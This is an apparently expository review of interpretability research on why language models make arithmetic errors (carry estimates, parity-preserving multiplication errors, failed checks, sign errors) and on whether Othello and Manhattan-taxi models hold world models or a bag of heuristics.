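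The two accounts differ on whether some close carries are harder than others. Bie and colleagues assume that all of them have the same error rate. Under Wen and colleagues' formula, a column that totals 9 is much more error-prone when the column to its right also totals 9. With noise of 0.05, the error rate would be about 42% or more at a potential of 0.99 or slightly above, but about 2% at 0.90. Sorting close carries by the total of the column to their right would be a good way to compare the two accounts.

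Noise could also explain why models seem to look only one digit ahead. When a model adds three numbers, the next column to the right contributes up to 2.7 to the potential, the one after that up to 0.27, and the third only up to 0.027, which is less than the noise. The model could therefore include every column in its estimate and still be unable to use the distant ones. In the two difficult examples in the table above, the potential is 1.01 for 246 + 155 and 0.98 for 256 + 142. Mistral and Gemma were right more often than wrong on such sums, which fits a noisy estimate but not a strict one-digit lookahead.

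### How strong the internal evidence is

Wen and colleagues examined the network's activations to test whether it calculates a carry potential, since the good fit only describes when errors occur. For a given column sum, the activations formed a path along which the potential increased and the model's answer changed from one digit to the next. Mistakes lay mostly in the gaps between digits along this path.

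They also moved activations along this path. In one example, the correct digit was 4 and the potential was 1.96, but the model wrote 5. A small push towards the lower carry corrected it. In another example, the model wrote 4 with a potential of 1.62, and changing the answer to 5 took a push about five times as strong in the other direction.

This evidence is weaker than it seems. The researchers made the change in the final layer, just before the model output a digit, using a direction that ran from cases where it wrote 4 to cases where it wrote 5. Moving activations in that direction would make 5 more likely however the model had calculated the carry. Answers near the boundary would also change more easily under almost any account. Intervening in an earlier layer, where the model combines the columns, would be more informative.

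The other test was a method for correcting mistakes, which used one probe to read the column sum from the activations and another to read the carry potential. The method kept the digit the model had chosen if it was consistent with the column sum and any carry within 0.1 of the estimated potential. Otherwise, it replaced the digit.

Suppose the probes give a column sum of 5 and a potential of 1.51 for the hundreds in 123 + 392 + 136. Any potential from 1.41 to 1.61 rounds down to a carry of 1, so the only acceptable digit is 6. If the model had written 7, the method would change it to 6.

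The method raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%, and the share of fully correct sums from 28.1% to 32.4%. It corrected about 30% of the wrong digits and left 98% of the right ones unchanged. In a variant that always enforced the estimated carry, replacing the estimate with the true carry raised digit accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%. Supplying the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so the carry is evidently the weaker part of the calculation.

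Wen and colleagues conclude that the model often contains the right information even when it outputs the wrong digit. The improvement from the correction supports this, but the probes were small neural networks trained on the correct values, so they may have done some of the arithmetic themselves. A simpler method, training a probe to predict the correct digit directly, worked about as well on Qwen3-4B and better on Qwen3-8B, so the correction's success is not specific evidence for the carry potential.

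Much smaller models provide the strongest evidence that the noise belongs to a single procedure. Wen and colleagues examined transformers from the project that had found an exact method of carrying in models trained only on arithmetic. A partly trained version made errors near whole-number potentials, as the language models did. In a fully trained version, the activations for different digits were more clearly separated. An exact procedure may therefore start out noisy and become more precise with training.

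### Multiplication errors that keep the right parity

The carry-potential formula did not work for multiplication in *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026), which tested five small open models on 16,991 problems, ranging from two single digits to a three-digit number times a four-digit number. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the formula's R² was −1.74, meaning it predicted the error rate worse than a constant would.

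One reason may be that carries in multiplication are larger and more variable. When a model adds three numbers, the potential stays below 3. In 99 × 99, the tens column totals 81 + 81 plus the 8 carried from the units, or 170, so the potential for the next column is 17.

Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% of the products right. It wrote 3,542 wrong digits in the tens column, and 92.7% of them had the same parity (even or odd) as the correct digit. Random errors would match the parity 44.4% of the time, because four of the nine possible wrong digits share the correct digit's parity.

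The units column is less informative. In that column, 89.8% of the wrong digits had the same parity as the correct digit, but chance alone would give 79.1%, because most products are even and the model wrote mostly even digits. The tens column has no such imbalance between even and odd digits.

In the highest columns, most errors were off by one instead (64% in the ten-thousands and 85% in the hundred-thousands), though only the largest products have these columns. Qwen's wrong answers differed from the right ones by only 1.1% on average.

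| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Products right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

These results suggest that Qwen3.5-2B uses several partly independent signals. A digit's remainders after division by 2 and by 5 are enough to identify it. If the model gets the first remainder right and the second wrong, it writes a wrong digit with the right parity. This failure is plausible because other models represent numbers on circles with periods of 2 and 5. A third signal that tracks magnitude could explain the small error in the answer's overall size. A single noisy carry would not produce errors that keep the parity, because a wrong carry changes a digit by one.

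Bolton and colleagues studied only the models' answers and left the internal mechanism to future work. The effect appeared only in Qwen models. The Llama and Gemma models may have been too inaccurate to show it. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, since Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right than the 2B model but kept the parity less often.

### Long chains of carries

Separate rules also explain some addition errors better than random noise does. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares accuracy on sums with different patterns of carries at three stages of post-training, the training that turns a model into an assistant. Accuracy was highest, at 96.8% to 100%, on sums in which a carry travelled across every digit. It was lowest, at 65.6% to 73.8%, on sums whose digits suggested a long chain of carries but did not produce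 one.

If noise near the threshold were the only problem, many long chains should be hard. In 444,445 + 555,555 = 1,000,000, every column except the units depends on the carry from its right, and the potential is exactly 1 throughout. A model could still get such sums right by recognising the pattern and applying a special rule. That rule would cause mistakes on sums that merely resemble the pattern, and the results show such mistakes. But the results combine immediate answers with answers that followed written reasoning, and the constructed chains may have been less varied than the other sums. The results are therefore suggestive, but they do not establish what the model does in a single forward pass.

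A recent experiment shows that the architecture does not force models to make these errors. *Don't Train It, Write It* (Rivadeneira Quintero, 2026) describes how an AI coding agent wrote an addition mechanism directly into two small Qwen2.5 models by adding attention heads and neurons whose weights it had worked out itself. While working, the agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits. All ten modified models, five of each size, got every sum right in a test of 3,000, with numbers of up to 30 digits. The larger original model got 2% or less of sums right at every length from 17 digits up.

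Ordinary training on similar material did not achieve this. Rivadeneira Quintero trained a small set of extra weights in the larger model on 25,600 sums. The model then got 91.5% of sums right at up to 12 digits, 13.0% at 13 to 20 digits, and none at 21 to 30. The difference suggests that the network can represent a working method but ordinary training does not find it, although some of what the agent added to the model also used more precise arithmetic than the rest of it.

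Even these mechanisms can fail to follow a carry through a run of five to eight consecutive columns whose digits add up to 9, with the exact length depending on the version. A run of five occurs in only about one in 4,000 random sums of 30-digit numbers, so the test would rarely have included one. The agent had designed a procedure for adding that still had limited lookahead, so finding such a limit in a trained model is not enough to show that the model relies on a bag of heuristics.

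## Failures to check a result, and sign errors that could be located but not fixed

Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found in *The Validation Gap* that four small models could add two numbers correctly but usually accepted a wrong sum if the rest of the solution agreed with it. To check a sum, the models relied on attention heads that compare digits without doing the addition. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied wrong plus and minus signs in longer calculations. They found late layers that help write the signs, and an edit there changed many wrong signs in four of five models. It did not repair the errors, because it also changed correct signs.

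### Solutions with one error or two matching errors

Bertolazzi and colleagues used short word problems with worked solutions. In a typical problem, Jane has 5 apples and gets 8 more. The solution is "5 + 8 = 13, so Jane has 13 apples." The model has to judge the solution with a single word, such as "valid" or "invalid". The researchers put an error in the sum, in the final answer, or in both.

| Model | 5 + 8 = 16, so 13 apples | 5 + 8 = 13, so 16 apples | 5 + 8 = 16, so 16 apples |
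|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 90% | 89% | 41% |

The researchers paired each wrong solution with a correct one, and a model got credit for a pair only if it judged both solutions correctly, so a model that called everything valid would score zero.

All four models always gave the right sum when they completed the equation themselves, so an inability to add does not explain the low scores in the last column. The Qwen model trained specially for mathematics was the best at noticing a single error and the worst at noticing two matching ones.

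### Heads that compare digits

The researchers traced these judgments to what they call consistency heads. One of these heads is in layer 12 of Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a model that reads numbers one digit at a time. The correct and incorrect sums all lie between 10 and 19, so their first digits always match. The head links the second digits strongly only when they match too, so it responds to 16 and 16 much as it does to 13 and 13.

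This check is a heuristic in the sense used for arithmetic neurons. It catches a miscopied number but not a wrong sum that was copied correctly.

To test the heads, the researchers ran Qwen-2.5-1.5B on solutions with two matching errors. In six consistency heads, they replaced the attention pattern with 3.1 times the pattern from a solution where only the sum was wrong. The model then rejected many more of the wrong solutions. Patching two to six heads also improved the other three models. The researchers used randomly chosen heads as a control and concluded that the consistency heads largely determine whether a model judges a solution to be correct.

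However, the patch only inserts the signal for mismatched digits, so the model outputs "invalid" without checking whether 5 + 8 is 16. The same patch would probably make it reject correct solutions, since their digits also match.

### A sum that arrives too late

A model can compute a correct sum and still fail to check a written answer against it, because information moves through the layers in one direction. A head in layer 12 can read only what earlier layers have written, at any token position. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, a linear probe could recover the correct sum only from the higher layers. The consistency heads are in layers 12 and 13, so they compare the written digits before the model's own sum is available. Later layers could in principle compare the written digits with that sum, but the models' scores suggest they rarely do.

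Bertolazzi and colleagues tested this explanation by moving the sum to an earlier layer. They took the residual stream from layer 22 at the first digit of the written sum and added it to layer 1 at the second digit. In 5 + 8 = 16, the model is already predicting the next digit when it processes the 1, so layer 22 should contain the correct digit, 3. Copying it to layer 1 makes the 3 available early enough to conflict with the written 6. Accuracy on matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points and fell little on solutions where only the sum was wrong.

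This is better evidence than the patched heads because it supplies the missing information rather than a ready-made verdict. But the paper does not make clear whether the correct solution in each pair received the same treatment. If it did not, the added vector may simply have disrupted the match between the two 6s. Llama-3.2-3B also improved much less than the other models. It does not split numbers into single digits, so moving information from one digit to the next may work less well on it.

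The study covers only one-word judgments and sums of two single-digit numbers. A model that first wrote out its own addition could compare the two results in the text.

### When the right answer is readable but the model still gets it wrong

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, selected a set of three-digit additions in which Gemma 2 2B got the first digit of the answer wrong half the time. From the model's last layers, one kind of probe could predict the digit the model was about to write, and another could predict the correct digit, each with about 90% accuracy or more. Since the two digits differed in half the cases, the second probe was not just detecting the model's answer.

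The probe for the correct digit worked only in late layers, although other probes could decode the input numbers by layer 5. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the probe was not itself doing the addition. They think it probably refined partial, noisy information about the result, which would fit the noisy carry estimates that Wen and colleagues proposed. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap on another task, where a probe identified the right value in 74% of the trials where the model gave a wrong one.

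Detecting an error did not usually lead to a correction. Sun and colleagues trained a detector on bare sums and applied it to 685 steps in the model's solutions to word problems. It flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong. When they told the model that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to redo the step, the model corrected at most 11.8% of the wrong steps, or about 21. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) also treats detection and recovery as separate problems, and suggests training models to respond to failed checks.

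Circuits can also be a poor guide to errors. Bertolazzi and colleagues traced their circuits using only solutions that the models had judged correctly. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well circuits reproduce a model's mistakes on a task where GPT-2 small has to name the recipient of an object. Four circuits each matched the full model's answer on at least 97.3% of the prompts it got right, but on at most 41.7% of those it got wrong.

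Part of this gap arises because errors are often close decisions, which small changes can reverse. But on this task the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with equally close correct answers. A circuit can account for a model's correct answers and still omit much of what causes its errors. When they added back attention heads that one circuit had left out, the share of errors it reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, with little effect on the correct answers.

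### One wrong sign in a long calculation

Agarwal and colleagues studied sign errors, in which a model gets the numbers right but writes a plus where there should be a minus, or the reverse. One task was finding the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, which combines four products with the signs +, −, + and −. In one solution, Qwen-2.5-72B wrote a minus before the third product. That term contributed +120 rather than −120, so the model answered 323 instead of 83.

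The other task was integration by parts, which uses the rule

∫ u dv = uv − ∫ v du

Each time a model applies the rule, it has to write another minus and carry it through the rest of the calculation.

The study covers Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4 (14B), Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. From more than 18,000 attempted problems, the researchers collected 1,528 sign errors and 1,725 correct solutions for comparison. They used 1,000 of these cases to choose layers and design the tests, and kept the other 2,253 to check predictions they had fixed in advance. Of the 29 predictions they scored, 23 held.

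They replayed each solution up to the token just before the sign and used the logit lens to measure how strongly each layer favoured the sign the model went on to write. Among errors with a clear preference at the end, this preference peaked in the last quarter of the layers in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and task.

The mistake may begin in an earlier layer than the one where the sign becomes visible. Most correct signs also peaked late, including those on plain subtraction problems in four of the five models. The logit lens detects only information already in the form of output tokens. If an earlier layer lost the information about which term came next, the lens might show nothing until a late layer converted that mistake into a minus sign.

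### Removing attention heads and MLP layers

The researchers next removed components and measured how this changed the wrong sign's lead, which is its score minus the other sign's score. On 147 determinant errors by Qwen, the lead averaged 5.19 logits. Replacing the output of one attention head at a time with zero or with its average had little effect in any model. In Qwen, removing the most effective head lowered the lead by 0.17 logits and corrected none of the 147 signs. Zeroing all the attention in that head's layer, layer 77, also corrected none.

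The MLP layers had a larger effect than the attention heads, the strongest of which had less than 7% of the effect of five MLP layers together. Removing the part of a single MLP layer's output that favoured one sign over the other lowered the lead by at most 0.46. Removing it from the five layers together lowered the lead by 2.52 and changed 24 signs, compared with about two for random sets of five layers.

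Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the layers write the sign redundantly and compensate for one another when one is missing. But compensation isn't needed to explain the numbers for Qwen. Five layers with effects of up to 0.46 each could lower the lead by as much as 2.3 if their effects simply add, close to the measured 2.52.

The attention results are also limited because the researchers removed only late heads, and only at the token before the sign, so an earlier head could still have supplied the wrong information. Removing a group of heads in Gemma lowered the lead by 0.80 on integration by parts, nearly as much as the 0.91 for the MLP layers.

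### Turning minus into plus

To try to change the sign, the researchers took the direction d in the residual stream that raises the score of "−" and lowers that of "+". They then edited the output h of two late MLP layers in each model:

new h = h − α(h · d)d

With α at 1, this removes the layer's push towards either sign. With α at 3, it reverses the push and doubles it.

Agarwal and colleagues concentrated on wrong minus signs, which outnumbered wrong plus signs by about two to one. In Qwen, layers 75 and 78 push towards minus even when the model correctly writes a plus. Layer 78 already did so before chat training. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that models learn this tendency from text that puts a minus sign before negative results, as in "−67", but no plus sign before positive ones. They have not measured how often this happens in training text.

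The table shows how often the edit turned a minus into a plus with α at 3.

| Model | Wrong solutions, determinants | Correct solutions, determinants | Wrong solutions, integration | Correct solutions, integration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 39% | 59% | 54% | 37% |
| Mistral | 34% | 63% | 76% | 75% |
| Llama | 35% | 95% | 81% | 100% |
| Qwen | 28% | 42% | 37% | 0% |
| Phi-4 | 3% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

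An equally strong edit along a random direction changed only one of 923 signs in wrong solutions, so the effect is specific to this direction. But the direction represents a minus sign, not whether that sign is wrong. On determinants, the edit changed correct minus signs more often than wrong ones in every model except Phi-4. Using the edit to repair solutions would require knowing in advance which signs were wrong.

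The researchers also tried copying average activations from correct solutions into wrong ones, but this repaired almost nothing. In Qwen, it changed at most 3 of 99 signs at any layer they tried. They conclude that the late layers carry nothing specific to errors. A simpler explanation is that an average over other problems cannot contain the right sign for the problem being repaired. Sandoval's repair at layer 10, by contrast, used activations from a correct answer to the same question.

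If Agarwal and colleagues are right that these layers do the same thing in correct and wrong solutions, the errors must come from the information that reaches them. The mistake would then begin earlier in the network, or at an earlier token, so editing the last layers would not address its cause.

### Why Phi-4 resisted the edit

Phi-4 had some of the latest peaks of the five models, yet the edit hardly ever changed its signs. The researchers had predicted this before running the final tests. Their main explanation is that the wrong sign's lead over the right one is too large for the edit to overcome. In the cases used to design the tests, the median lead on determinants was 17.8 logits, or odds of more than 50 million to one. The edit typically removed less than half of the lead.

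They also found that at least 15 MLP layers contributed to the sign. The two they edited supplied only 19% of the total push from MLPs on determinants. Much stronger edits sometimes worked. With α at 12, editing one layer changed 12 of 57 signs.

Agarwal and colleagues also suggest that layers with a fixed push towards minus are easier to edit than layers that amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen, but their results do not support this well. Llama is their clearest example of amplification and Qwen of a fixed push, yet the edit changed more wrong signs in Llama. A better explanation is how much the edit lowers the wrong sign's lead compared with the size of that lead. In the final tests on integration by parts, Llama's wrong signs, plus and minus together, had an average lead of about 15 logits. The edit lowered the lead of the wrong minus signs by about 21 logits on average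 and changed 13 of 14.

Phi-4 is weaker evidence for the paper's title than it appears, because the researchers may not have located its mechanism. They measured localisation by the share of errors that peak in the last quarter of the network, which in Phi-4 is ten layers. Removing the five layers they chose lowered the lead on determinants by only 0.19 logits, while removing random sets of five lowered it by 2.70 on average. The study shows that knowing roughly when a sign becomes visible is not enough to change it, but leaves open whether knowing more precisely where the error begins would be enough.

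## Board games and street maps as tests outside arithmetic

Researchers have had a similar dispute over whether models trained on board games and taxi routes have a "world model", an internal representation of the situation their text describes, or only local rules that usually produce acceptable output. The best-studied example, a small network trained on Othello moves, has both, because it uses many local rules to work out the positions on the board. Another network gave nearly perfect taxi directions in Manhattan, but the street map implied by its routes was badly wrong. A later study found a fairly accurate map inside that network and traced many of its errors to failures to track the taxi's position.

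### A network trained on lists of Othello moves

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of moves therefore shows which squares are full but not the current colour of the disc on each one.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each token stood for a square, and the training data included neither the board nor the rules. On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one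 of the four possible opening moves.

They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, compared with 1.7% for probes that were small neural networks. To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, the researchers changed its activations until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of mistakes from 2.68 to 0.12, and it worked equally well on boards that no legal game can reach.

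Linear probes had failed because they were looking for the wrong labels. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty. Editing the board also became simpler:

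new activation = old activation + α × direction for "mine"

Here α sets the strength of the edit. Adding such a vector in each layer changed the owner of a disc, and the average number of mistakes fell from 2.72 to 0.10.

From about the middle of the game, however, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the network's complete representation of the board. Editing that representation still changed the moves at this stage, so Nanda and colleagues suggested that the network has more than one way to find legal moves.

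Later work found similar representations in other models. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) reported that seven language models trained on Othello, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, learned the layout of the board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained small models on several variants of the game and found that one board representation worked for every variant.

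### The rules that compute the board

None of this explains how Othello-GPT works out the board. jylin04, JackS and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, looked for the answer in individual neurons. One of their examples is neuron 421 in layer 1, which follows this rule:

If the opponent has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's.

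The four squares form a line from the edge of the board to D4, a centre square that is never empty. If the squares between A4 and D4 are full, the opponent has probably just captured along this line. An earlier neuron, number 377 in layer 0, blocks the rule when B4 is empty.

The rule can be wrong because it doesn't check who owns the discs. The opponent may have captured along another line, in which case B4 belongs to the current player. The neuron fires anyway, and later layers correct the mistake. The rule also covers only these squares, not the same pattern elsewhere on the board. Across many games, the representation of a square often switched back and forth in the first few layers, as it would if many fallible rules were adding evidence for different answers.

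Other neurons use the board to find legal moves. A move is legal if at least one line from the empty square contains one or more of the opponent's discs followed by one of the player's own. The post counts 1,036 such patterns, although 76 are for the four centre squares, where nobody can play. In layers 4 to 6, neurons that each detect patterns for a single move covered 75.2% of the patterns almost perfectly, with an F1 score above 0.99. The F1 score combines missed patterns and false alarms.

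Removing one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, so other components must support the same moves. In the last layer, removing such a neuron raised the probability by 15 points, which suggests that those neurons suppress moves that earlier layers have promoted too strongly.

jylin04 and colleagues concluded that their best guess was a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside it. They also suggested that the model's rare illegal moves might come from unusual boards that its rules handle badly. They did not test this, so the errors are not yet evidence for the rules.

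A follow-up study, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025), described neurons with decision trees, short chains of yes-or-no questions about the board. The trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well (R² above 0.7). The researchers then removed the neurons for one pattern that makes a move legal. For squares away from the centre, the move's probability fell by 6.2 percentage points when that pattern was present and by 3.1 points when a different pattern made the move legal. The neurons are therefore partly specific to their patterns, but the trees leave much of the calculation unexplained.

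### How a board and local rules can coexist

The board representation and the rules are different parts of the same calculation. Neuron 421 adds evidence to the board representation, and the pattern neurons in later layers use it. A probe can recover an accurate board from the combined evidence even if each rule is sometimes wrong. Editing the board representation changes the model's moves, regardless of how the network computed that representation.

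Some of the rules are also consistent with an exact algorithm. A move is legal whenever one of the listed patterns is present, so a complete set of perfect pattern detectors would identify exactly the legal moves. A conventional program would make the same checks one after another. The rule for A4 is a better example of a heuristic because it can give the wrong answer.

A person can update the board after each move, but this method is difficult for Othello-GPT because it takes up to 60 consecutive steps and the network has eight layers. In the discussion of the post, one reader argued that any fast parallel procedure might look like a mass of unrelated local checks. The reader proposed asking whether a short description could generate all the rules, in which case the network might count as running an algorithm. Finding separate neurons for separate squares does not settle this, since a network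 that checks the whole board at once may need them anyway.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to give directions between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and a series of moves such as "north" or "east". Some models learned from shortest routes and others from random walks. All of them chose a legal next move almost every time, and 97% of the routes produced by the model trained on shortest routes were the shortest possible.

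Checking that a model's moves are legal is a weak test of whether it has learned the map. The researchers illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random keeps no record of the board, yet more than 99% of its moves are legal because columns are rarely full.

They therefore introduced a test called compression. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, the same moves are possible afterwards. The test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after both routes. The true map would score 1. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10, and the one trained on random walks scored 0.50.

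The researchers also drew a map from 6,400 routes produced by the random-walk model, adding a false street only when a route could not be traced using real ones. The map contained streets that ran in impossible directions or crossed over others. When they instead used correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, the map was much closer to the real one.

The researchers also tested the model with detours, sometimes replacing its move with a random legal one and making it continue from there. The table shows how many of the finished routes were valid.

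| Chance of a detour at each step | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding*, Vafa said accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67% after 1% of the streets were closed. The experiment in the paper forced a wrong turn with 1% probability at each move, rather than closing streets. The difference matters because the training routes averaged about 40 moves, and at that length about a third of routes would include at least one detour. The model trained on shortest routes, which had never seen a wrong turn in training, must therefore have failed on most of the routes that had one.

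Vafa and colleagues also tested two versions of Othello-GPT. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and played almost perfectly after detours, while the one trained on championship games scored 0.00 and usually failed after detours. The network that jylin04 and colleagues had studied was also trained on random games. A network that uses a large collection of local rules can therefore pass a strict behavioural test for a coherent world model, at least on a small board.

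### A good map and a lost position

In Harvard's *Does AI understand?* (2025), Vafa said of the taxi model: "It just didn't really have any kind of conception of Manhattan." Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) reached a different conclusion in *World Modeling in Transformers* by examining the activations of the model trained on random walks. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the taxi's position at least 90% of the time. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection next to the destination, the model usually chose the correct move from there.

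The model also represents the streets. The researchers inserted an intersection into its activations, gave the model a move and checked which intersection became more active. The correct intersection had the largest increase for 76.6% of streets and was among the top five for 93.3%.

The model makes errors partly because it represents thousands of intersections with a small, shared set of directions in its activation space. On long routes, when the destination is still far away, the signal for the current intersection weakens, and the signal for another can exceed it. The model then chooses a move for the wrong intersection. This confusion often causes no error, because intersections with the same legal moves have similar representations.

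When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position after every move, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Many of the errors therefore occur because the model loses track of its position, but the compression score was still well below 1 even with this correction.

Despite their result, the original criticism still largely applies to the models trained on shortest routes. In one of these, they could identify only 12.7% of intersections at least 90% of the time. Changing the training task may help. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports better compression when models trained on shortest routes learn to predict several moves ahead instead of one.

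### Planetary orbits and new tasks

A model might represent the state of its world but not use that representation when learning something new. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by giving trained models small amounts of data on new tasks and examining how they generalised.

One transformer predicted the orbits of simulated planets almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched these predictions. They found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and concluded that the model had learned piecemeal heuristics.

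The result shows that the model did not readily apply Newton's law, but it is weaker evidence that the model used heuristics. The simulation ignored the pull between planets, so each orbit was a simple ellipse. A model could predict the orbit with an exact geometric method, as Kepler did before Newton, without representing force. A search for formulas can also return meaningless ones when the predictions are poor, whatever the model has learned.

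When Vafa and colleagues trained Othello models to draw the board, the drawings often contained errors but still allowed exactly the right legal moves. They suggest that the models recover only "enough of" the board to find those moves. This is compatible with the accurate probes, because the probes had far more training data and tested whether the information was present rather than how readily a model used it for a new task.

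### How far the comparison with arithmetic goes

Many of Othello-GPT's neurons resemble the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic. The taxi model's errors are more like missed carries, since in both the model seems to have much of the right structure but to estimate one quantity unreliably, either the taxi's position or the carry.

But local rules can cover more of Othello than of addition. The board has a fixed size, and roughly a thousand patterns define every legal move, whereas sums can be of any length and a carry can cross all the columns. Predicting legal moves is also a more forgiving test than addition, where each sum has only one right answer. An Othello position usually has several legal moves, and a model that represents the board slightly wrong may still predict legal ones.

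Othello-GPT has only 25 million parameters, about one three-hundredth as many as Llama 3 8B, but it only predicts Othello moves. With about 16,000 MLP neurons for this one task, it has little need for a compact method, and jylin04 and colleagues warn that it may therefore be unrepresentative of language models. A language model has to use its neurons for many tasks. Llama, for example, uses the same 28 neurons for sums, months and hours.

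Models trained on random games and random walks were also more coherent than those trained on expert games and shortest routes, perhaps because the random data includes situations that good players and drivers avoid. For the games, the amount of data could be another reason, since there were 20 million random games but only about 140,000 championship games. Quantity is a less likely explanation for the taxi models, because a model trained on 31 million nearly shortest routes scored 0.05 on compression, lower than the model trained on 2.9 million exact shortest routes.

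## Whether the bag of heuristics describes model cognition in general

The findings on arithmetic and Othello support the claim that, within a single forward pass, models often combine many partial mechanisms that run in parallel. Some writers have taken the findings as a description of how language models work in general, but this goes beyond the evidence. The findings do not establish whether the mechanisms form an organised method. They also provide little evidence about models that reason in writing, which can carry out an exact procedure one small step at a time.

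### Heuristics as the general rule

The AI researcher Melanie Mitchell (2025) argues for the general claim in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. For Mitchell, a world model should not only predict well but also be abstract and easy to use for answering new questions, like an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system. Mitchell thinks Othello-GPT's rules are closer to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted where the planets would appear by adding small circles to larger ones. The rules produce legal moves but are specific to one version of the game, so the network could not easily adapt to a 10×10 board. Mitchell accepts that the network represents the board, after trying with collaborators to disprove that finding and failing.

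Mitchell expects larger models to work in a similar way because they have so much room for specific rules. People probably have to find compact abstractions because their working memory, speed and energy are limited, but a network with billions of parameters has less need to. Relying on specific rules would make the models brittle in unfamiliar situations.

However, training does push models somewhat towards compact methods. Beckmann and Queloz point out that the small networks in the grokking experiments moved from memorised sums to a general procedure only when training included a penalty on large weights, which favours simpler solutions.

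Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* (September 2025) puts the claim more strongly, describing today's models as collections of disconnected and sometimes contradictory rules of thumb. It compares them to the blind men who each touch one part of an elephant. Othello is a poor example of this, because probes recovered nearly the whole board from the network, and editing that representation changed its moves. The article makes a better point about robustness, which is that a consistent street map lets a driver find a way around an obstruction. The taxi models trained on shortest routes did fail after small detours.

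The forum essay *The Heuristics Hypothesis* (2024) makes the strongest claim, arguing that neural networks contain only a bag of heuristics and that powerful ones need nothing more. It defines a heuristic as a simple, local function learned from the training data, such as a lookup or an if-then rule. On this view, each layer contains many heuristics, and later layers use their outputs. Networks would then generalise by combining heuristics in ways that never occurred in training, and even planning could consist of heuristics. The essay uses heuristics to explain why models work, rather than why they break, as Mitchell does. It argues less confidently that heuristics will suffice for human-level AI, but predicts that all deep networks will rely on them for the next ten years, however capable they become.

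### Mechanisms that serve many tasks

Llama uses some of the same components in different tasks, which would not happen if it had only a separate rule for each situation. The same 28 neurons help with sums, months, weekdays and hours. Naganna and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B, a probe's accuracy at reading the answer first passed 50% at layer 19 whether the problem was written in symbols, words or code. The three formats also matched one another in the two smaller Llama models, though at other layers.

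Beckmann and Queloz describe a mechanism outside arithmetic, the induction head, that is even less tied to content. It completes repeated sequences. If "Michael Jordan" has already appeared once, the model predicts "Jordan" after a second "Michael". One attention head marks each token with the token before it, and a later head finds the token marked as following "Michael" and copies it. This works equally well on random tokens, so stored associations can't explain it. Researchers worked out the steps in a two-layer model, but the evidence that large models use them is mostly behavioural.

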